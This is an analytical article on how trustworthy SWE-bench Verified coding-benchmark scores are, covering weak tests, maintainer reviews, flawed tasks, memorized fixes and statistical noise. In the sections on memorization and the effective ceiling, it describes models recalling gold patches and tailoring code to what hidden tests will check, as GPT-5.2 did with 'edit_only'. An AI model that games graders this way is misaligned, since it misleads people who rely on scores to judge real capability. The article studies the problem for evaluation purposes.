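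In astropy-14365, for example, Astropy reads a file format in which the word `NO` marks a missing value and case doesn't matter. The gold patch accepts any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No`, and it passes because the existing tests contain only `NO` and `no`.

Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent, and lowered scores by 14.6 percentage points on average. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and from first place to fifth. live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro fell less, from 77.4 to 65.4 percent, and moved from second place to first. All 30 systems changed rank, though many of the changes reflect small score differences that would need a statistical test to confirm.

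#### Why SWE-ABS found so much more than UTBoost

The SWE-ABS study compared its tests with UTBoost's on the same 11,041 patches. It counted a task as strengthened if at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. UTBoost strengthened 10 tasks (2 percent), and SWE-ABS strengthened 251 (50.2 percent). The UTBoost study reported 26 strengthened tasks, but it covered a different set of systems.

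Yu, Cao and colleagues attribute their advantage over UTBoost to their focus on untested code and plausible mistakes, but their own breakdown suggests that three quarters of it came from their first batch of tests, before they searched for untested lines or used mutants. That batch strengthened 190 tasks. The search raised the number to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251.

That head start could come from the model, the information it was given, or both. SWE-ABS used GPT-5, a much stronger model than UTBoost's GPT-4o. GPT-5 also saw the gold patch while writing tests, whereas GPT-4o worked from the issue, the original tests and the unrepaired code. The study does not separate the two effects, but it does show that the method works with another recent model. On a sample of 50 tasks, the open model GLM-4.7 strengthened the tests for 31, as many as GPT-5.

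### When the added tests are too strict

A model that sees the gold patch may write tests that demand its accidental details. Those tests would reject correct fixes, as the existing narrow tests already do. *TestJack* (2026), a method for checking the results of coding benchmarks, starts from a dilemma: tests based on the gold patch penalise harmless differences from it, but tests that a model writes from the issue alone may contain wrong expectations.

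*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured how often AI-written tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, using 619 tasks from other benchmarks and 82,579 candidate patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the best of the main set-ups produced tests that distinguished the old code from the gold patch in 59.3 percent of tasks. The tests also accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every incorrect one in only 9.2 percent of tasks. The study used each benchmark's official tests to decide which patches were correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may come from those tests.

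SWE-ABS also generated tests fitted to the gold patch. The researchers inspected its tests for all 500 tasks and found the problem in 53 of them. In pytest-7205, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain binary values. The gold patch fixed the crash and also happened to shorten the displayed value to 42 characters. One generated test required the output to be no longer than 42 characters, a limit that was not in the issue.

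The researchers rewrote or removed such tests before calculating the results above. They also repeated the calculation without the 53 tasks. The remaining tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2 percent of the total, and lowered scores by 11.2 points on average. The tests they identified as too strict therefore cannot explain most of the effect.

They may have missed other over-strict tests, because they had to find them by reading the tests. OpenAI's reviewers used the same method in 2024 and missed many. Even after correction, the tests reject about 11 patches in each affected task, compared with 8 in the other strengthened tasks. The affected tasks may be easier to get wrong, or some of their tests may still be too strict.

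Yu, Cao and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this is the share of tasks with a fitted test, not the share of correct patches that the new tests reject. A manual check of 100 rejected patches does not provide that second figure either, because the two researchers who sorted them by type of error had no category for correct patches. They assigned 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller groups.

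Many of the errors are real, though. In sphinx-8265, one system's patch turned the valid Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is invalid. The 19.8 percent figure may be too high because of over-strict tests, but the new tests will also have missed some wrong patches.

| Study | Passing patches examined | Found or estimated wrong | Average drop in score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, all developers' tests | 877 from 3 systems | 68 (7.8%) | 4.5 |
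| Wang, Pradel and Liu, estimate from inspected sample | 877 from 3 systems | About 11% | 6.4 |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | Those of 45 systems | 169 | About 0.8 |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 systems | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues, without the 53 tasks | 11,041 from 30 systems | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 |

### What maintainers would merge

In a study published in March 2026, METR used human judgment instead of extra tests. It asked four active maintainers whether they would merge AI-written patches into their projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

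The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, in copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each issue. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to expect new tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a grader.

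Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent, though they rated about 85 percent of the 47 as at least four fifths of the way to being ready. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this 68 percent baseline, so a model with a rate of 34 percent would get an adjusted score of 50.

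METR's counts imply that the models passed the automatic tests on about 56 percent of the tasks, on average, and that maintainers would have merged a patch on about 21 percent. Maintainers thus accepted a little under 40 percent of the models' passing patches, compared with 68 percent of the human-written patches. The gap between the models' automatic scores and the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 points, or 24.2 after adjusting for inconsistent reviewers. METR concludes that, even after this adjustment, roughly half of the models' passing patches would not be merged.

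The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent, and recalculating the gap at those two values gives roughly 17 and 30 points. There is little doubt that the gap exists, since it also appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the high figure may partly reflect that person's standards.

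#### Wrong behaviour and poor style

A rejected patch is evidence of a weak test only if the code does the wrong thing, because even a thorough functional test cannot detect poor style. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant the patch had bugs or did not properly resolve the issue, "breaks other code" meant it damaged something else in the project, and "code quality" covered problems such as wordy code or not following the project's conventions.

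Style explains only part of the gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* attributes many rejections to basic functional errors. The mix of reasons for rejection also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that maintainers rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

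METR does not claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. Epoch AI has improved its scaffold since those runs, which raised scores significantly.

The study also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the automatic tests, and found a valid patch for only one task. METR did not choose these patches at random, and they are too few to establish how common unfair tests are. Still, the results suggest that in these three projects the grader accepted unsuitable patches more often than it rejected good ones.

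### How weak tests hide differences

Weak tests can produce a tie on a task where one model's fix is right and another's is wrong. On django-10973, a model that correctly converts the password to text and one that doesn't both get the point, so the task adds nothing to the gap between their scores.

Tests that accept wrong fixes may have hidden a large difference between two systems in the SWE-ABS study. A June 2025 version of TRAE scored 75.2 percent on the original tests and Sonar Foundation Agent scored 75.0, a difference of one task. With the stronger tests, TRAE scored 58.0 and Sonar 64.2, which put Sonar 31 tasks ahead. This is one of the largest reversals among the 30 systems, and over-strict tests or chance may have contributed to it. But the gap between the highest and lowest of the 30 scores also widened, from 8.4 points to 12.8.

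The ranking is much more stable when the systems differ widely in ability. Yu, Cao and colleagues also retested 29 models that had all used the same minimal scaffold and had originally scored between 8.0 and 74.4 percent. Only 12 changed rank, and none moved more than three places. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that weak tests can lead to wrong rankings of models. The risk is greatest among systems with similar scores.

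Maintainers can also see differences that the grader doesn't measure. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had similar numbers of passing patches to review, 63 and 61, but maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were 50 and 39 minutes based on the automatic grader's results, but 8 and 2 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact times are unreliable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but the relative difference between the two models was much larger under the maintainers' decisions.

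None of the systems in these studies scored above 80 percent on the original tests. Models that later scored about 96 percent may write more careful code, but passing the same weak tests does not show that they do.

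## The effective ceiling and how models passed it

The effective ceiling of SWE-bench Verified is the highest score a solver can reach by writing correct fixes without knowing the tests' hidden requirements. When OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, the leading scores seemed to be just below that ceiling. Six weeks later, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above it.

### Where the ceiling should be

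OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks. If no model can pass any of them, 418 tasks remain and the ceiling is 83.6 percent. The leading score at the time was 80.9 percent, about 13 tasks lower. A simple explanation for the slowdown was that the best models had almost run out of tasks they could pass.

Epoch AI's estimate that 5 to 10 percent of tasks have errors puts the ceiling between 90 and 95 percent. If none of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged could be solved, the ceiling would be 76.6 percent. That is too low, because a model will often happen to write a fix that the tests for those tasks accept. Flaws in the tasks that OpenAI did not review hardly affect the ceiling, since o3 passed those tasks consistently.

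None of these figures is a hard maximum. OpenAI's count includes tasks that are extremely difficult but not impossible, which a model may sometimes pass. Actual scores are a better guide to what is possible. Claude Opus 5 passed 485 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's test, so at most 15 can be impossible.

### What a high score implies

A simple formula shows how much a model must have achieved on the flawed tasks:

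*S* = (1 − *f*)*c* + *fq*

Here *S* is the score, *f* is the share of tasks that are flawed, *c* is the share of sound tasks the model passes, and *q* is the share of flawed tasks it passes. A wrong fix that passes a weak test still counts toward *c* or *q*.

Suppose OpenAI's count is right, so that *f* = 0.164, and a model passes every sound task, so that *c* = 1. Mythos Preview's score of 93.9 percent is an average of 469.5 tasks per run. Only 418 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 51.5 of the 82 flawed tasks on average, which makes *q* at least 0.63. Anthropic reported 96.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, which is 480 tasks. At least 62 of them must be flawed, so *q* is at least 0.76.

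The table repeats this calculation for several Claude models, using Epoch AI's two error rates as well as OpenAI's.

| Model | Score (%) | Lowest *q* if 5% are flawed | If 10% are flawed | If 16.4% are flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
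| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

If Epoch AI's lower estimate is right, the best models' scores need little explanation. But if OpenAI's count is right, these models pass most of the tasks that the company's engineers considered impossible or nearly so.

These are minimum values, because a model that fails some sound tasks must pass more flawed ones to reach the same score. There are about five times as many sound tasks as flawed ones, so each one-point drop in *c* requires a rise of about five points in *q*. Many combinations of *c* and *q* can therefore produce the same score. The next table uses OpenAI's count, and a dash marks a combination that cannot produce the score.

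| Share of sound tasks passed (*c*) | *q* for a score of 80.8% | *q* for 93.9% | *q* for 96.0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | – | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0.98 | – | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.98 | – |

If one model scores 93.9 percent and another scores 96.0, the second may be better at ordinary bug fixing, or the two may be equally good at it while the second passes ten more flawed tasks. The second could even be worse on the sound tasks (*c* of 0.96 against 0.98) and still score higher because it passes more of the flawed ones (*q* of 0.96 against 0.73). Even the 13-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview could have come entirely from flawed tasks, if both models passed 96 percent of the sound ones.

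That extreme case is unlikely, but the total scores cannot rule it out. Anyone with a list of the 82 tasks and each model's result on every task could calculate *c* and *q* directly, but OpenAI's announcement names only a few of the 82.

### Signs of remembered solutions

A model trained on the human fix may reproduce the function name or error message that a narrow test requires. Memorization should raise *q* more than *c*, because a strong model would pass most sound tasks without it.

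OpenAI first noticed signs of this in its own models, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks, GPT-5.2 had a *q* of about 0.38. A model with that *q* could score up to 89.8 percent, so February 2026 already offered evidence that models could exceed 83.6 percent.

One of the 31 was django-14725, which concerns forms for editing several database records at once. The user wants a way to stop people adding new records through such a form. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, but the issue does not specify one. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It noted that the code it had been given might predate that change, and decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

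An engineer working on the issue at the time could not have known what the next version's release notes would say. But GPT-5.2 could have learned the parameter from text about later versions of Django, without seeing the benchmark. A developer could remove every copy of SWE-bench from a model's training data and still leave this kind of hint in place.

#### Questioning three models

OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to question the other model and draw out details of the task. GPT-5 could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong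 cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

Gemini 3 Flash produced the clearest example. Given only the ID of django-11099, it described the bug (Django accepted usernames ending in a line break). It also reproduced the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns, and gave the correct file and line numbers.

The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. For django-11451, GPT-5.2 had the task's ID and part of the issue's title, which said that Django shouldn't query the database "when username is None". It answered with the same two lines that the human fix adds:

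```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. The human fix adds them after Django has checked whether the login name arrived under another label, such as "email". GPT-5.2 put them before that check, which would lock out users of any site that uses another label.

For astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The human fix deletes these lines, so they were part of the old code that every solver receives. The answer shows that the model remembered Astropy's source code, but it is weak evidence that the model remembered the fix, because the question already included the goal of stopping the automatic conversion that this code performs.

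OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It does not report how many tasks produced strong evidence of this, so its test can't show how much memorization raises a score. OpenAI also says that models that have seen a problem are more likely to solve it, because they know what the underspecified tests require, but it details only one case, `edit_only`.

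#### Naming the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested memory more systematically in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and an issue's text, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

The researchers compared Verified with 200 other tasks from the original SWE-bench, 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects. Some issues mention a file path or contain an import statement that reveals one, so the researchers also calculated accuracy without those issues. The table shows the two models that did best on Verified.

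| Tasks | o3, all issues (%) | o3, no paths in issue (%) | Claude Opus 4, all issues (%) | Claude Opus 4, no paths in issue (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 | 73 | 66 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69 | 63 | 71 | 65 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59 | 50 | 56 | 47 |
| Other popular projects | 55 | 47 | 56 | 42 |

The paper's abstract contrasts 76 percent on Verified with at most 53 percent on projects outside SWE-bench, although a chart in the paper shows up to 56 percent. The outside projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which Liang and colleagues chose because they were likely to be in the models' training data.

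o3's accuracy was 17 points lower on newer issues from the same 12 projects than on Verified, but only another 4 points lower on issues from other projects. The age of an issue therefore seems to matter more than familiarity with the project, as we would expect if the models had seen the older fixes in training. But newer issues may also involve newer files, which a model could not name from its knowledge of the older code.

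Liang and colleagues also take the gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench as a sign that models have memorized the more popular set. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear issue texts, which make the right file easier to guess. For the four Claude models, the gap is also at most 2 points once issues containing paths are left out.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) reports a much larger effect. Models were six times better at finding the edited files on Verified than on comparison tasks, even though they were given so little context that finding the files should have been logically impossible. The difference between this result and the factor of about 1.4 for o3 shows how much such results depend on the comparison tasks and the set-up.

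In a normal run, a model can search the project for the right file. Remembering the file's name saves some work but does not reveal a task's hidden requirements, so this test gives only indirect evidence about flawed tasks.

#### Reproducing the human code

Two other experiments by Liang and colleagues come closer to testing whether models remember the fix. In the first, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked eight models to write them. They gave the models the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions. They then measured how many of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the human version (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or symbol).

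Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap on Verified, at 34.9 percent. Its overlap was 28.7 percent on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2 percent on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9 percent on other projects.

A fix may leave much of a function unchanged, so a high overlap could mean only that the model remembers the old code. The researchers therefore checked whether each answer was closer to the fixed version or the faulty one. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were between 2.7 and 6.2 points closer to the fixed version. A good programmer who had read the issue would also produce code closer to the fix. On the newer issues, however, six of the eight models came closer to the faulty version, even though they had read those issues too. Memory of the older fixes would explain the difference, which is only a few points.

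In the other experiment, the models saw only the code before each change, without the issue, and had to continue it. The researchers counted a task as compromised if a model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7 percent for o3-mini to 31.6 percent for Claude Opus 4. Some matches could be luck, because a changed passage may be a single predictable line. The paper gives no rate for other benchmarks that would show how often this happens.

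The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, before any model had passed 83.6 percent. Based on these results, later models probably also remember some of the fixes, but the experiments cannot show how much this helped them exceed the ceiling.

### Working out what the issue leaves out

A model can sometimes meet a hidden requirement without remembering it. OpenAI accepts that some models might create the `get_annotation` function in pylint-4551 by intuition. The test file also imports `get_visibility` from the same place, so the name at least fits the project's style.

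Wide tests are probably easier to pass this way than narrow ones, because a thorough model may fix a related fault without being asked, as sympy-18199 requires. But OpenAI found only 26 tasks with wide tests, plus 7 with other faults. If Mythos Preview had passed all 33 and every sound task, it would still have needed to pass 18 or 19 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests to reach 93.9 percent. Claude Opus 5 would have needed to pass 29 of them to reach its own score.

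To pass a narrow test, a model usually has to match a particular detail, and sometimes several at once. In pylint-4551, a model that independently got the function's name, location and return value right half the time each would pass one time in eight. An error message may be easier to guess if the project words similar messages the same way.

A model may also get better at predicting what a grader will check. GPT-5.2's reasoning about `edit_only` mentions the hidden tests that would grade its work. A model that adds likely parameters or extra features in case hidden tests check for them may pass more flawed tasks.

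### Tasks the audit may have misjudged

The engineers may also have misjudged some tasks. If most sensible fixes pass a test that the engineers considered too narrow, a model can pass it without memory or unusual insight.

Mistakes in the audit could explain part of the high scores, but probably not all of them. For such mistakes alone to account for Claude Opus 5's 96.0 percent, at least 62 of the 82 labels would have to be wrong, which is unlikely because at least six engineers reviewed each task. If only 35 percent of the 138 audited tasks were flawed, the rate Epoch AI found in its own sample of difficult tasks, there would be 48 flawed tasks and the ceiling would rise to 90.4 percent. Opus 5 would still have had to pass at least 28 of those 48.

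OpenAI has not reported how many of the 82 tasks o3 passed in several of its 64 runs, though it already has the data. Any such task would be hard to call impossible.

OpenAI's argument may be circular. It treats GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks that engineers judged almost impossible as a sign of contamination, but the model would also have passed them if the engineers had overestimated their difficulty. The reasoning about `edit_only` settles the question for only one of the 31 tasks.

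A reported score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, also exceeds the apparent ceiling. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so the ceiling would be about 70 percent if models could pass none of them. Anthropic reports 80.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5, which would mean the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The true share would probably be higher, since Pro's tasks are harder and the model likely failed some sound ones too.

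Memorization is a less convincing explanation for the scores on Pro. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch word for word. Pro still has some contamination, though. Anthropic's system cards described it as having "no public ground-truth leakage" in April and May, but changed "no" to "reduced" from June. Still, the scores on Pro suggest that models can pass many tasks that auditors consider broken, even when they are less likely to have seen the answers.

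### Anthropic's memorization screen

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported signs of memorization in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, even though it had tried to remove benchmark material from the training data. On one problem, the model devised, built and tested its own solution, but at the end it reproduced the exact helper functions from the human solution, apparently from memory.

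To measure the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the solver had memorized it. Claude looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or distinctive comments that matched the original. It was told to ignore similarities that any competent solver would produce. A second, rule-based check searched for long stretches of identical comments.

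Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and the older models it used for comparison. If any attempt looked memorized, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models and recalculated their scores. No single probability cut-off for memorization is clearly right, so Anthropic repeated this across the whole range. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout, although the results became unstable once fewer than about 30 problems were left.

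Anthropic set its reference cut-off at 0.7, low enough to catch most memorized problems, accepting some false alarms. This cut-off removed 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark, or 40 to 75 tasks on Verified. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On Verified the full lead was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. That full lead was about 65 tasks, of which at most about 25 can have come from the flagged group.

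The screen also turned up evidence of memorization. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and put flagged problems back, the pass rates of the two older models fell, which means those problems were harder for them than the rest. Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly the same. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems. It still concludes that memorization does not explain the model's improvement, partly because the model also did better on private coding tests that are not in any training data.

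The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that copying the auditor can recognize does not account for most of the lead over Opus 4.6. The auditor compares the text of two patches, so it may miss cases where a model recalls only one useful fact, such as the name `edit_only`, and writes the rest itself. Anthropic calls its method conservative because it removes problems that the older models may have memorized. But removing a problem that both models passed, or that only Opus 4.6 passed, increases Mythos Preview's percentage lead.

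#### Do the flagged tasks overlap with the flawed ones?

We could learn more about the ceiling from the screen if we knew how many of the flagged tasks were also among OpenAI's 82. Mythos Preview still passed roughly 94 percent of the tasks that remained at the reference cut-off. If the screen had removed 75 tasks and all were flawed, only 7 flawed tasks would be left among 425, and the ceiling for that group would be 98.4 percent. In that case, memory could account for nearly all of the model's success on flawed tasks.

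If the flagged tasks were instead a random mix of sound and flawed ones, the ceiling for the remaining tasks would still be about 83.6 percent. Mythos Preview would then have passed most of the remaining flawed tasks without visible copying, which would suggest either inference by the model or mistakes in the audit. The system card does not name the flagged tasks, so nobody outside the company can check which case is closer to the truth.

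The same problem arose with the next release, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic said in a footnote to the announcement that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. The blogger ddxgz objected in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic had published the full score without naming the flagged problems.

#### Later system cards

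Anthropic did not publish new screening results with its later Verified scores. For Claude Opus 4.8, and again in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it referred readers to the screening section of the Mythos Preview card. It listed Claude Opus 5's score of 96.0 percent without mentioning a screen alongside it. The published analysis therefore covers a model that scored 93.9 percent but none of the models that scored higher.

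The training data of those newer models may also have included more information about the benchmark's answers. Claude Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026, three months after OpenAI published its article about the benchmark. The article names `get_annotation` and `edit_only`, explains why the tests need them, and prints three gold patches in full. There is no evidence that Opus 5 learned anything from it, but training on the article could teach a model those requirements even if its developer had filtered out the original GitHub pages.

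## How much of a gap is chance or test conditions

Some gaps between scores would disappear if we ran the same systems on the benchmark again, or on different computers. Suppose system A resolves 375 of the 500 tasks (75 percent) and system B resolves 400 (80 percent). We need to know whether that 25-task gap could be luck before asking whether B is better at fixing bugs or has merely memorized more of the answers.

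### The error in a single score

The simplest calculation treats the 500 tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. A different sample would contain slightly more easy tasks or slightly more hard ones, and the score would change. The standard error measures the typical size of that change. For a system that resolves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is:

*SE* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is 1.94 percentage points for A and 1.79 for B. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so A's runs from 71.2 to 78.8 percent and B's from 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

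The intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real, because it is unlikely that A was unlucky and B lucky to the full extent that their intervals allow. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, here 2.64 points. The five-point gap divided by 2.64 gives a *z* of 1.9. A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96, which two equally good systems would reach by chance about 5 percent of the time. The gap falls just short, so someone who stopped here might dismiss it as noise.

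This method is too pessimistic because A and B attempted the same 500 tasks. If those tasks happened to be unusually easy, both scores would be higher.

### Counting only the tasks where two systems differ

A paired comparison uses only the discordant tasks, which one system resolved and the other failed. If *b* tasks were resolved only by B and *c* only by A, the gap between the scores is *b* − *c* tasks.

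If the systems were equally good, each discordant task would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour one as the other. The difference between heads and tails in a series of tosses typically has a size of about the square root of the number of tosses. We can therefore measure the gap against that square root:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

This is McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It requires the number of discordant tasks, meaning those that only one of the two models solved. A reasonable value is 61, the median that *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports between neighbouring entries in the top thirty of the public leaderboard.

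With 61 discordant tasks and a 25-task gap, B must have resolved 43 tasks that A failed, and A must have resolved 18 that B failed. That gives a *z* of 3.2. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven once or twice in a thousand comparisons. A one-point gap is 5 tasks, which would split the same 61 tasks 33 to 28 and give a *z* of 0.64. Equally good systems would differ by at least that much in more than half of comparisons.

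The smallest gap that reaches the threshold is 1.96 × √61, or about 15 tasks (3 points). A system with a true advantage of that size would still miss the threshold in about half of comparisons. An advantage would have to be about 22 tasks (4.4 points) to reach the threshold in four out of five comparisons.

Adjacent systems on the leaderboard have nearly equal scores, and two systems five points apart may well have different results on more than 61 tasks. The table shows how much this matters.

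| Discordant tasks | *z* for a 5-task gap | *z* for a 15-task gap | *z* for a 25-task gap | Smallest significant gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | 0.90 | 2.69 | 4.49 | 2.2 |
| 61 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 3.20 | 3.1 |
| 101 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 2.49 | 3.9 |
| 175 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1.89 | 5.2 |

The last row shows why the earlier, unpaired test gave a *z* of 1.9. If A's success on a task were independent of B's, we would expect about 175 discordant tasks, which gives the same *z*. In practice, two strong coding systems produce far fewer, because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both. A five-point gap remains significant up to about 160 discordant tasks.

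This test requires both models' results on each task, not just their totals. Scores of 375 and 400 could involve anywhere from 25 to 225 discordant tasks, giving a *z* anywhere from 5 down to 1.67. The public leaderboard publishes results for each task, but a developer's announcement usually gives only a percentage.

Very close to the top of the scale, the total scores alone can show that a gap is not statistically significant. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 5 resolved 485 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 481. Opus 5's lead would be clearest if it had resolved every task Sol did and four more. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so even that lead would not be significant.

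A five-point gap, such as 75 versus 80 percent, can therefore be a real difference on these tasks, so the common claim that it means almost nothing is wrong, at least as a statement about chance. A one-point gap usually can't be told apart from luck, but that doesn't prove the two systems are equal, because 500 tasks are too few to reveal a small difference. The test also counts only wins and losses, not what caused them. B's 25 extra tasks might come from better debugging, remembered fixes, skill at guessing what narrow tests require, or a computer with more memory.

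### Running the same model again

A model's score can vary with the benchmark creators' choice of tasks, chance differences between runs on the same tasks, and how evaluators set up the test. The standard error above covers the first two together, but not differences in set-up.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) directly measured how much chance affects the result of a single run. They tested three open models in two scaffolds, each at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its next word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total.

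The standard deviation between runs of the same combination ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Mistral's Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5 percent at its recommended temperature in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Its worst run scored 61.8 percent and its best 65.0 percent.

The paper's abstract emphasizes a larger figure, that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in ten runs, which is usually about three standard deviations. Two runs chosen at random are typically much closer. Still, Bjarnason and colleagues are right that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be luck if each system ran only once, because a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

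Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, did not make the runs identical. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. On django-9296, which asks for a way to loop over the pages of a long list, two zero-temperature runs of the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. The first run then proposed to search for the relevant class, searched a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second proposed to check Django's source code, searched a whole directory, found the right place and resolved the task.

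Many tasks can flip like this while the total barely moves. If we pick five of Devstral-2's ten attempts at each task, it succeeds at least once on 76.2 percent of tasks but all five times on only 49.1 percent. That leaves about 135 tasks on which the outcome of a single attempt was partly luck. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes one of the first scaffolds, reports six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original collection. All six scored between 17.3 and 18.7 percent, but the system resolved 32.7 percent of the tasks at least once.

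Devstral-2's standard deviation of 1.1 points is 5.5 tasks. If luck on one task is independent of luck on the others, two runs of the same unchanged system with that spread disagree on about 60 tasks (2 × 5.5²). Neighbouring leaderboard entries disagree on about as many, with 61 discordant tasks in the paired test. Much of the disagreement between leading systems could therefore be luck, though they score higher than Devstral-2 and may be more consistent. The paired test already allows for this luck, because a task that flips at random is equally likely to favour either system.

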